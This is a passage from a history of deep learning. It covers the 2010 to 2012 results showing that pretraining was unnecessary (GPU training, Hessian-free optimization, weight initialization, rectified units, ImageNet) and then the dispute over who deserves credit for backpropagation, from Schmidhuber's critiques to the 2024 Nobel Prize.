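Ranzato and colleagues had set the previous record of 0.39 per cent with a convolutional network whose first layer was pretrained. The new network made four fewer errors on 10,000 digits, too small a difference to show that plain backpropagation was better, although Cireşan and colleagues called it significant. But the result did show that pretraining was unnecessary for an error rate this low. Training a network with nine hidden layers at all was also striking, since Erhan and colleagues had been unable to train five without pretraining.

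This work removed the obstacle of computing time. The graphics card ran the forward and backward passes about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, which would have needed around six months to train the best network. Few people would have waited that long for an experiment they expected to fail. Cireşan and colleagues suggested that nobody had published such a test partly because deep networks "at first glance" seemed no better than shallow ones.

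They concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. The experiment supports this for digits, where distorting the images provides an almost endless supply of labelled examples, but such examples are harder to get for most tasks. A follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), lowered the error rate further by averaging the predictions of seven such networks.

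### Narrow valleys instead of local minima

Hinton and Salakhutdinov's deep autoencoders were stronger evidence for pretraining, because training them without it had failed completely. But in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, Martens (2010) trained the same networks from random starting weights by using a different descent method.

He suspected that gradient descent had been moving too slowly and had not been stuck in local minima. Suppose that the error depends on two weights, a and b:

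error = 50a² + ½b²

This is a narrow valley that curves 100 times as sharply across as along its length. The gradient is 100a for the first weight, a, and b for the second weight, b. With a learning rate above 0.02, a swings from side to side by ever larger amounts. With a rate of 0.01, a reaches 0 in one step, but b shrinks by only 1 per cent per step and needs about 230 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value. The error then falls so slowly that training might well seem to have stopped.

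A second-order method also uses the curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes. Here the curvatures are 100 and 1. Dividing each part of the gradient by its curvature gives steps of a and b, so both weights reach 0 in one step.

In a real network, the weights also affect one another's gradients. The digit autoencoder had about 2.8 million weights, so a full table of these effects would have had around 8 trillion entries. Martens avoided calculating the table by computing only how the gradient changes along one chosen direction at a time. Kim and colleagues had shown that this takes little computation, and in 1994 Barak Pearlmutter had described an exact way to do it for neural networks.

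The next table gives the squared error per test image. Martens ran the 2006 method for longer than Hinton and Salakhutdinov had, which improved its results.

| Images | Pretraining, 2006 method | Random weights, Martens's method | Pretraining, Martens's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curves | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Handwritten digits | 2.72 | 2.78 | 2.46 |
| Handwritten digits, with a penalty on large weights | 2.61 | 2.55 | 2.28 |

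Martens's method cut the error on the curves by three-quarters, and pretraining did not reduce it further. On the digits, pretraining still gave the lowest error on new images, although it made almost no difference to the error on the training images. This fits Erhan and colleagues' finding that pretraining improved generalization on digits. But Martens had shown that the failure of 2006 was one of optimization, and that a better optimizer could overcome it.

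Martens's method was complicated, but a simpler one soon worked too. According to *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, Chapelle and Erhan trained the same kind of autoencoder in 2011 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, adding only a better choice of random starting weights. They beat the 2006 result, though not Martens's.

### How large the starting weights should be

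That choice came from Bengio's group in Montreal. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010), Glorot and Bengio tried to explain why networks with random starting weights did so much worse than pretrained ones.

Their argument concerns variance, which for numbers that average 0 is their average squared size. Suppose a unit receives n inputs and multiplies each by its own random weight. The products are as likely to be positive as negative, so they partly cancel, and it is their variances that add up:

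variance of the total = n × variance of the weights × variance of the inputs

Glorot and Bengio mainly considered units such as the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which resembles a sigmoid but runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at 0. Near 0, a unit's output almost equals its total input, so each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by n times the variance of the weights, where n is the number of inputs to each unit. The same rule holds for the error signals passed backward, except that n is the number of units in the following layer.

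Researchers commonly drew the initial weights uniformly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to each unit. Numbers drawn uniformly between −r and r have a variance of r²/3, so these weights had a variance of 1/(3n), and each layer cut the variance of the signal to a third. After five layers the variance was 1/243 of its original value, and the signal was about a sixteenth of its original size. After 20 layers the signal was about 1/59,000 of its original size.

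To keep the signal steady, n × variance of the weights should equal 1 in both directions. If two neighbouring layers differ in size, no single variance meets both conditions, so Glorot and Bengio used a compromise:

variance of the weights = 2 ÷ (units in the layer before + units in the layer after)

For two layers of 1,000 units, this means drawing the weights from the range −0.055 to 0.055 instead of −0.032 to 0.032. This small change matters because its effect multiplies from layer to layer.

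The analysis also showed that the old starting weights gave gradients of about equal size in every layer at the start of training, contrary to the usual picture of vanishing gradients. The early layers had strong values and weak error signals, while the late layers had the reverse, and the gradients are products of the two. They became unequal only as training went on.

Sigmoid units had a further problem. Early in training, the random hidden layers produce nothing useful, so the network reduces its error by pushing the last hidden layer's outputs towards 0. A sigmoid unit's output gets close to 0 only at the flat end of its curve, where hardly any error signal can pass back, whereas a tanh unit's slope is greatest at 0. In a network with four hidden layers, the last hidden layer stayed in this state for a long time before it recovered, and in a network with five it never recovered.

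The table gives the test errors of networks with five hidden layers.

| Units and starting weights | Artificial shapes | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs | Small ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, usual weights | 82.6% | 2.21% | 57.3% | 70.7% |
| Tanh, usual weights | 27.2% | 1.76% | 55.9% | 70.6% |
| Tanh, new weights | 15.6% | 1.64% | 52.9% | 68.6% |

On the shapes task, which had nine possible answers, the sigmoid network did little better than guessing. The new initial weights made a large difference on that task and a modest one on the others. Glorot and Bengio concluded that keeping the signals steady from layer to layer removed "a good part" of the gap between ordinary and pretrained networks.

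Their formula also helps explain why Cireşan's network with nine hidden layers could learn. Its weights started between −0.05 and 0.05, and its units used a version of tanh with a slope of about 1.14 at 0. For layers of 1,000 units, these values give a factor of about 1.09 per layer, close to the ideal of 1.

### Units that do not flatten out

Good starting weights keep the signals steady only at the beginning, because training changes the weights and can push tanh units onto the flat parts of their curve. A rectified linear unit's curve is flat on only one side. The unit outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. If ten such units in a chain are all on and the weights between them are 1, the error signal passes through unchanged, whereas less than a millionth of it would get through ten sigmoid units.

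No error signal passes back through a rectified unit that is off. Threshold units had a similar problem, but they have no useful slope even when they are on. In a wide layer of rectified units, some are usually on for any given example, and different examples switch on different units.

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, found that rectifier units did as well as tanh units or better. With large labelled data sets, the networks reached their best performance without pretraining. They could still benefit from extra unlabelled data, but they no longer needed pretraining to be trainable.

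Speech researchers soon adopted rectified units. Deng and colleagues reported that networks with these units learned much faster but also overfitted faster, fitting accidental features of the training examples. Dropout, a technique from Hinton's group, was very effective against overfitting. It leaves out a random selection of hidden units at each training step, so that no unit depends on particular others being present.

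### ImageNet, 2012

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, combined rectified units, graphics processors and a very large labelled data set. They trained their network on 1.2 million labelled photographs to sort images into 1,000 categories. It had five convolutional layers followed by three densely connected ones, the last of which output the classification. The design was broadly LeCun's from the 1990s, but the network had 60 million weights, about a thousand times as many as LeNet-5, and was trained on 20 times as many images.

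The contest counted an answer as correct if the right category was among a program's five best guesses. In 2012 the Toronto entry had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, while the runner-up had 26.2 per cent. That was a difference of about 11 photographs in every 100, whereas earlier disputes over digits had been about a few images in 10,000. The winning entry averaged several networks, but a single one had an error rate of about 18 per cent, still far below the runner-up's.

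Krizhevsky and his co-authors left out unsupervised pretraining to keep their experiments simple, although they expected that it would have helped. Their result shows that a network could win by a wide margin without pretraining, but not that pretraining was useless for photographs. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton later credited the result with almost halving the error rate for object recognition and bringing about the rapid adoption of deep learning in computer vision. All three had an interest in that success, but the margin of the win is on record.

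### Three explanations of the revival

As a technical explanation for the revival, the pretraining algorithm of 2006 accounts for the results of 2006 to 2009 much better than for those of 2012. The early autoencoders depended on it, as far as anyone knew at the time. The speech networks used it, but it improved their results by only about a point where researchers measured its effect. The ImageNet network did not use it.

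Cheap computation and large labelled data sets explain more of the later results. Even the case for pretraining relied on faster hardware, because Mohamed and colleagues needed a graphics processor to train their networks. But researchers still had to decide what to run on that hardware. They had put small neural networks on graphics processors by 2005, and NVIDIA made its chips much easier to program in 2007, yet Cireşan and colleagues could find no attempt before their own to train very large plain networks on digits.

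Researchers' expectations therefore also mattered. Hinton was referring to this change of mind when he compared restricted Boltzmann machines to "historical enzymes". An enzyme speeds up a reaction without being used up, and the reaction could usually happen without it, only more slowly. Taken literally, the comparison implies that pretraining made the revival happen sooner but was not necessary for it.

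The history of the experiments supports this more modest claim. Glorot and Bengio began by asking why pretrained networks did so much better. Martens chose the autoencoders of 2006 as his test because they were known to be hard. Krizhevsky and Sutskever worked with Hinton. Much of the evidence that pretraining was unnecessary therefore came from people who had taken up the problem, or kept working on it, because of pretraining. In speech recognition, the students who moved from Toronto to the large companies took a working training method with them, and Deng and colleagues wrote that it had mattered at first to find "any reasonable way" of training deep networks that beat the alternatives.

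Cireşan's work is the main exception. He worked in Schmidhuber's group, which had a long history with deep networks. The group's interest in them did not depend on Hinton's results, although it cited pretrained networks as results to beat. Its experiment is the best evidence for the view that faster hardware would have made pretraining unnecessary anyway.

The hardware and data needed for the revival would almost certainly have arrived without the work of 2006. Demand for computer graphics paid for the chips, speech companies had already collected thousands of hours of recordings for their older systems, and the ImageNet contest was open to every method. Someone would also have had to train a large network from random weights for long enough, with weights and units that let the signals through, when most researchers expected this to fail. This seems likely for images, since convolutional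 networks had worked without pretraining since 1989 and Cireşan's group was ready to try. It is less certain for speech, because the large groups took up deep networks through people and results from Toronto. Without the work of 2006, the revival would probably have started with images and come somewhat later, but nobody can say by how many years.

### What lasted

By 2013 researchers could replace nearly every part of the 2006 recipe, including the restricted Boltzmann machine, the sigmoid unit and layer-by-layer training. They still trained the whole network with backpropagation, which had been the final stage of training in almost all of these systems, with or without pretraining.

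Pretraining without labels returned on a much larger scale in language models. These models first learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The text needs no labels because each next word serves as the target. Developers then train the model further for particular uses. The first of OpenAI's GPT models, short for "generative pre-trained transformer", appeared in 2018. Hinton and colleagues had already used the terms "generative pretraining" and "fine-tuning" for speech networks in 2012. They had also predicted that pretraining would help most where labelled data were scarce, as they usually are for text.

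Shared terms are weak evidence that one method came from the other, however, and the methods differ in important ways. All the layers of a language model are trained together by backpropagation, and most of what the model learns comes from pretraining, whereas in 2006 pretraining served mainly to find good starting weights. Next-word prediction also has older sources. The lower network in Schmidhuber's 1991 stack learned to predict its next input, which is closer to this task than anything a restricted Boltzmann machine does. The 2012 Switchboard system contained a simple, much older kind of language model, which estimated each word's probability from the two words before it.

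## The dispute over credit, from 2014 to the Nobel Prize and after

Nearly every deep network that succeeded after 2012 relied on backpropagation, so credit for the method became valuable. On 22 July 2014 Schmidhuber sent a short history, *Who invented backpropagation?*, to a machine-learning mailing list. He wrote that misleading accounts were easy to find, and that he had consulted the original papers and talked to some of the pioneers.

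Schmidhuber credited Linnainmaa with the efficient algorithm and Werbos, as far as he knew, with its first use for neural networks. In one sentence, he credited Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams with having "significantly contributed to the popularisation" of the method. He claimed no part of backpropagation for himself and accused nobody of misconduct, but his tone became much sharper the following year.

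### The *Nature* review of 2015

In May 2015, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton published a review of deep learning in *Nature*. They wrote that "several different groups" had independently discovered during the 1970s and 1980s that backpropagation could train multilayer networks. They cited Werbos's thesis, Parker's report and two of their own papers, LeCun's from 1985 and the 1986 *Nature* paper that Hinton co-wrote.

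The sentence is defensible if it refers only to neural networks, although it leaves out Amari's 1967 proposal. But it does not mention that control engineers and Linnainmaa had published the calculation earlier. LeCun, at least, knew about the control engineers' work, since he had discussed Bryson and Ho's textbook in the late 1980s.

Schmidhuber (2015), in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, answered with nine complaints. He said the three men had given themselves the name "Deep Learning Conspiracy". He objected that they failed to mention backpropagation's inventors and credited the 2006 revival only to their own laboratories. He also disputed their statement that most computer-vision researchers had abandoned convolutional networks until 2012. His own group's networks had won a traffic-sign contest in 2011. By his account, they did twice as well as people and three times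 as well as the nearest rival program, which LeCun had co-authored.

The critique also contains a rule that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it and the popularizer for popularizing it. People who reinvent something and later learn that it was already known "must at least make it clear later". This standard is reasonable because it does not require anyone in 1986 to have known about theses written in Finnish, but it does apply to a review written in 2015.

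The reviewers had to cover a whole field with about a hundred references, and they were not writing a history. But they chose to include a sentence on who discovered backpropagation, and one more reference would have corrected it.

### The Turing Award and the Honda Prize

In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, to Bengio, Hinton and LeCun. The official citation honours them for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" and does not mention backpropagation (reproduced in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*, 2019). ACM's press release (2019), however, said that Hinton, with Rumelhart and Williams, had "demonstrated" that backpropagation let networks discover their own internal representations, and that LeCun had "proposed an early version" of the algorithm.

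Both descriptions are careful, but the association named nobody who had worked on the algorithm earlier, so a reader would probably conclude that it dates from the 1980s. The association was more clearly wrong to write that the use of neural networks for recognizing patterns "had been introduced in the 1980s", since Rosenblatt's Mark I had learned to recognize the letters of the alphabet about twenty years earlier.

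In September 2019 the Honda Foundation in Japan awarded Hinton its annual prize of 10 million yen. The announcement (Honda, 2019) listed backpropagation among the technologies that Hinton "has created", and stated that he and his collaborators had "introduced" it in 1986. This is wrong even for the 1980s, because Parker and LeCun had both published the year before. The biographical sketch on the foundation's *Honda Prize Laureates* page is better. It states that Hinton, Rumelhart and Williams "showed" that networks can learn useful representations, and does not credit anyone with inventing backpropagation.

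Schmidhuber responded in 2020 with a 6,300-word document. According to Synced, he granted that Hinton had made significant contributions, but listed six "false and/or misleading attributions" in the announcement. He also suggested that Hinton was partly responsible for them, because Hinton's best-known publications had left out essential earlier work.

Hinton replied on Reddit that he had "never claimed" to have invented backpropagation. He acknowledged that there were "previous inventors that we failed to cite" and said that he and his co-authors had not known the history when they first published. He wrote that press reports calling him the inventor were "completely wrong", and that this was a rare case of an academic feeling he had received too much credit. He added that this would be his last word on the subject.

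The reply settles the question about Honda, since Hinton and Schmidhuber agree that Hinton did not invent backpropagation. It does not explain why the 2015 review left out the inventors of the 1960s. A Reddit comment is also a poor way to correct the record, because people who look up a *Nature* article are unlikely to see it. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind hoped that people would credit ideas instead of individuals, but readers can trace an idea only through the people who published it.

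### What the Nobel committee wrote

On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to John Hopfield and Hinton for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The academy's press release, *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), names the Boltzmann machine as Hinton's invention and does not mention backpropagation.

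The Nobel Committee for Physics did discuss backpropagation in its longer scientific background. It wrote that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had "reinvented" a scheme for calculating the derivatives, which others had already applied to "related problems". It cited Werbos's 1982 paper and Linnainmaa's thesis for this. It added that, "more importantly", the three had shown that the method could train networks with a hidden layer to do tasks that are impossible without one. They had also explained what the hidden units did.

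This is very close to Hinton's 2020 position and is the most accurate of the award texts. But Linnainmaa and Werbos appear only in the reference list, and the committee cited none of the control engineers. The phrase "related problems" also understates Werbos's contribution, if Schmidhuber is right that the 1982 paper applied the method specifically to neural networks.

Journalists and commentators often gave a simpler account. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* (2024) describes backpropagation as an algorithm that Hinton was working on with Rumelhart. It notes that gradient descent was not new, but its account of the algorithm names no earlier inventor. Fortune (2024) reported two days after the announcement that critics, including Schmidhuber, thought the prize overlooked Werbos and Amari.

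In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, Marcus defended Werbos, who had been bad at marketing his work. "Good marketing does not imply priority", Marcus wrote, comparing the case to Voltaire's promotion of Newton on the Continent, which took nothing away from Newton. He also quoted Steve Hanson, a long-time defender of Hinton, who agreed that the committee did not know the history of neural networks very well. However, the committee's references show that it knew more about the history of backpropagation than most journalists did.

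In *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, Grossberg objected to both awards and named Amari, Werbos and Parker among those who had developed backpropagation before Hinton. According to Werbos, Grossberg had dismissed his work in the early 1970s.

### The plagiarism charge

Bradford (2025), in *IAIFI Research Panel*, announced a discussion of the prize in March 2025. Schmidhuber replied that the prize was "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". He wrote that Hopfield and Hinton had republished methods from Ukraine and Japan without citing the original papers, and had not credited them in later surveys either.

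Schmidhuber used a broader definition of plagiarism than the usual one of copying. His definition, found in some university guides, includes unintentional plagiarism. On this view, an innocent rediscovery becomes a deliberate offence if the authors learn of the earlier work and do not publish a correction. He conceded that the unintentional kind "may very well be partially the case here".

The evidence does not support the charge that Rumelhart and his co-authors copied backpropagation. They cited the rivals they knew about, and nobody has shown that they had seen Linnainmaa's or Werbos's work. Schmidhuber's complaint about the later surveys is stronger, but "failure to cite" describes their fault more accurately than "plagiarism". The 2015 review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton was incomplete, but it did not present backpropagation as theirs alone.

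Schmidhuber also wrote that the committee had cited Linnainmaa and Werbos correctly, and that the outcry would have been even greater if the prize had been for backpropagation. He accepted that experiments by Rumelhart and colleagues had shown that backpropagation "can yield useful internal representations". He and the committee therefore agreed on the main facts about backpropagation, and their dispute was mostly about other methods.

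### The case for Amari and Fukushima

The charge has more substance in the case of the associative memory for which Hopfield won his half of the prize. This is a network that stores patterns in its weights and can recover a whole pattern from a damaged one. Suppose it has four units that can each be +1 or −1, every pair is connected with weight 1, and the stored pattern has all four units at +1. If we change one unit to −1, it receives a total of 3 from the others and goes back to +1. Each of the others receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and stays at +1.

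Amari described a network of this kind in 1972, ten years before Hopfield. Durham University's *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI* (2024) argues for Amari on the grounds that his learning algorithm was mathematically equivalent to Hopfield's. In his reply to Bradford, Schmidhuber adds that Hopfield's 1982 paper cites two later papers by Amari on another subject, but not the one from 1972. The citations show that Hopfield knew of Amari, but not that he had read the 1972 paper.

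Hopfield did add a proof that his network, in which the units change one at a time, must settle down. In Amari's network, the units all change together. If two units have a connection of weight 1 and start at +1 and −1, changing them together makes them swap values for ever. If only the first one changes, both are at −1 and stay there. Schmidhuber argues that the difference hardly matters in practice, but the proof helped physicists analyse such networks. The Nobel committee cited Amari's 1972 paper, but only as one of six references for early work inspired by magnetism, and did not describe its contents.

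Amari's claim to backpropagation is weaker because he proposed gradient descent for hidden units but not an efficient way to calculate the gradient. The Durham article does not make this distinction clear. It also calls backpropagation "one of Hinton's key contributions to the field", which is close to the attribution that Hinton had rejected.

The case for crediting Fukushima concerns the convolutional network and the rectified unit, which he used in 1969. He never claimed to have trained networks by backpropagation. The Nobel committee named Fukushima and traced convolutional networks to his neocognitron, whereas the Turing Award announcement credited LeCun with developing them and did not mention Fukushima.

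Fukushima and Amari were mentioned again on 24 September 2026, when the Tokyo company Sakana AI appointed Schmidhuber as its chief scientific adviser. Sakana AI's announcement, *The Next Frontier* (2026), calls Fukushima "the original architect" of convolutional networks and Amari "the true pioneer of Hopfield Networks". The Japanese version is more cautious about Amari, crediting him with research that preceded Hopfield's. The announcement does not mention backpropagation, and it is weak evidence about history because the company was recruiting researchers to Tokyo and had an obvious interest in Japan's past achievements.

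Schmidhuber has also renewed his claims for his own group's 1991 work. Maier writes in *Five Months in Munich* that the new development is the support of David Ha, who leads research at Sakana AI. Ha is an active researcher rather than a historian, so his endorsement is better evidence of Schmidhuber's influence on him than of who published first.

### Failing to find, failing to cite and winning a prize

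People who argue about Hinton and backpropagation often run together three complaints that need different evidence.

One valid criticism is that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams failed to find the earlier work. The oversight was understandable because that work was scattered across several fields, and the referees evidently did not insist that they cite it.

Another accusation is that they failed to cite the work once they knew of it. The relevant evidence is what each author knew and what he wrote afterwards. LeCun knew the control literature decades before the 2015 review, which counts against him. It counts in Hinton's favour that he publicly credited other inventors in 2020, but against him that the review had named so few of them.

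The third complaint is that Hinton received prizes for other people's work. Ludlow, in *About that Nobel Prize in Physics…*, directs this complaint at the Nobel organization, noting that Hinton did not lobby for the prize and at first thought the phone call was a prank. This seems fair, because winners do not write their own citations. Hinton's publications may have misled Honda, as Schmidhuber suggests, but Hinton had credited Rumelhart with the idea in an interview published before the award.

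Ludlow overstates his case when he writes that the organization made no effort to discuss earlier ideas, because the scientific background starts with McCulloch and Pitts in 1943. Ludlow traces the Boltzmann machine back to Thomas Hobbes's 1651 account of trains of thought. If such distant ancestors counted as inventors, Leibniz would deserve credit for backpropagation because it uses his chain rule.

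### Four rules for assigning credit

Credit could go to whoever first published the efficient algorithm, which Schmidhuber says was Linnainmaa in 1970. A publication date does not depend on fame, language or salesmanship. Everyone who trains a network uses this algorithm, whatever its first author wanted it for.

Who deserves credit, however, depends on what counts as the algorithm. If it has to work for any sequence of operations, the credit goes to Linnainmaa. Kelley has a good case if it only has to work for ordinary layered networks, which need little more than he published in 1960. Schmidhuber himself conceded in 2014 that the later refinements may have seemed obvious to the control engineers.

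Credit could also go to the first person to apply the algorithm to neural networks. Network researchers of the 1960s had not found the calculation in the control journals, so seeing that it solved their problem was an achievement in itself. This rule favours Werbos, but his 1974 thesis barely mentions neurons, and he did not clearly apply the algorithm to networks until 1982. If Galushkin's 1974 book contains the derivation that the LessWrong post describes, Galushkin was earlier. Someone could check this by reading a few pages of the Russian text.

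Hinton prefers to credit those who showed what backpropagation could do. His position has more merit than his critics usually admit, because by the early 1980s the equations were not the main obstacle. Even Minsky and Hinton had doubted that the method would work in practice, and only experiments could prove them wrong.

Amari's student Saito is the difficult case for this rule, having reportedly trained hidden units in 1967 or 1968 to separate classes that no single threshold unit could. If so, the Nobel committee's "more importantly" applies to the 1986 work only because the committee was writing about one particular method. The 1986 work is still distinctive for studying what hidden units learn, as in the family-tree experiment.

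Schmidhuber points out that computing was about 1,000 times cheaper in 1985 than in 1970. That made the larger experiments much easier, but the exclusive-or run needed fewer than 100,000 arithmetic operations, which a large computer of the early 1970s could have done in seconds. Werbos had the equations and access to computers but did not publish such an experiment, which strengthens the claim of Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, who did. But Rumelhart and Williams deserve as much of this credit as Hinton, and Rumelhart, the first author, died in 2011, before any of these awards.

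Finally, one can treat backpropagation as a repeated discovery with no single inventor. This view fits the record best, and Michael Jordan took a similar one in the 2018 essay quoted on Hacker News, writing that Rumelhart had "rediscovered" a method from control theory. But the phrase "several different groups" can easily leave out the earliest ones, as it does in the *Nature* review, so it is informative only when accompanied by names and dates. The discoveries were also not all equally independent, since Werbos had read some of the control literature by 1974.

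A historian can use all four rules, because each applies to a different question. But a prize committee has to choose a few living people, and at most three can share a Nobel Prize.

### Merton and Stigler

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that several people normally make the same scientific discovery independently. Once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people are interested in a problem, more than one of them will probably solve it. This fits the mid-1980s well, when Parker, LeCun and the San Diego group published within months of one another. Liu makes a similar point about an earlier period, arguing that control theory leads "almost inexorably" to backpropagation.

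Merton's theory does not explain why the calculation took so long to spread from control engineering to neural networks. It also does not settle whether an author should have cited a predecessor, since even an almost inevitable discovery can have an earliest publication.

In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), Merton had explained why such disputes are so bitter. Scientists are rewarded mainly with recognition for originality, so a missing citation deprives them of part of their reward. He noticed that bystanders often argue on a scientist's behalf, much as Schmidhuber has for Linnainmaa and Amari. In a 1968 paper, Merton described the "Matthew effect", the tendency of famous scientists to get too much credit for shared work. The Honda announcement fits this pattern, because it credited the best-known author of the 1986 papers with creating the algorithm.

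In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He named this Stigler's law but credited it to Merton, so that the law would be an example of itself. The Hopfield network is another good example. The law applies only loosely to backpropagation, which isn't named after anyone. It also doesn't identify who should get the credit. If the Hopfield network were renamed after Amari, someone could object that Kaoru Nakano also published an associative memory in 1972.

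### Claimants as historians

Many of the people who have written this history also took part in it.

| Author | Stake in the history |
|---|---|
| Dreyfus | Derived the control formulas from the chain rule in 1962 |
| Werbos | Applied backpropagation to neural networks |
| Griewank | Rediscovered the reverse mode in 1987 |
| Grossberg | Has his own priority claims for neural network models |
| Schmidhuber | Pretrained deep networks in 1991 and co-invented LSTM |
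| LeCun, Bengio and Hinton | Published versions of backpropagation (LeCun and Hinton) and led the revival of 2006 (all three) |

People with a stake in the dispute can still give accurate accounts of it. Participants know where the documents are, and without Schmidhuber's persistence far fewer people would have heard of Linnainmaa. Some also credited others. Dreyfus named the procedure after Kelley and Bryson, and Griewank listed many people who had found the reverse mode before he did. Olazaran, a sociologist with no claim to credit, is more detached, but his work is about the perceptron controversy and covers little of the later dispute.

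The most reliable statements are those that go against the speaker's interest. Hinton wrote that others had invented backpropagation long before Rumelhart, and Schmidhuber granted that the experiments of 1986 had shown something useful.
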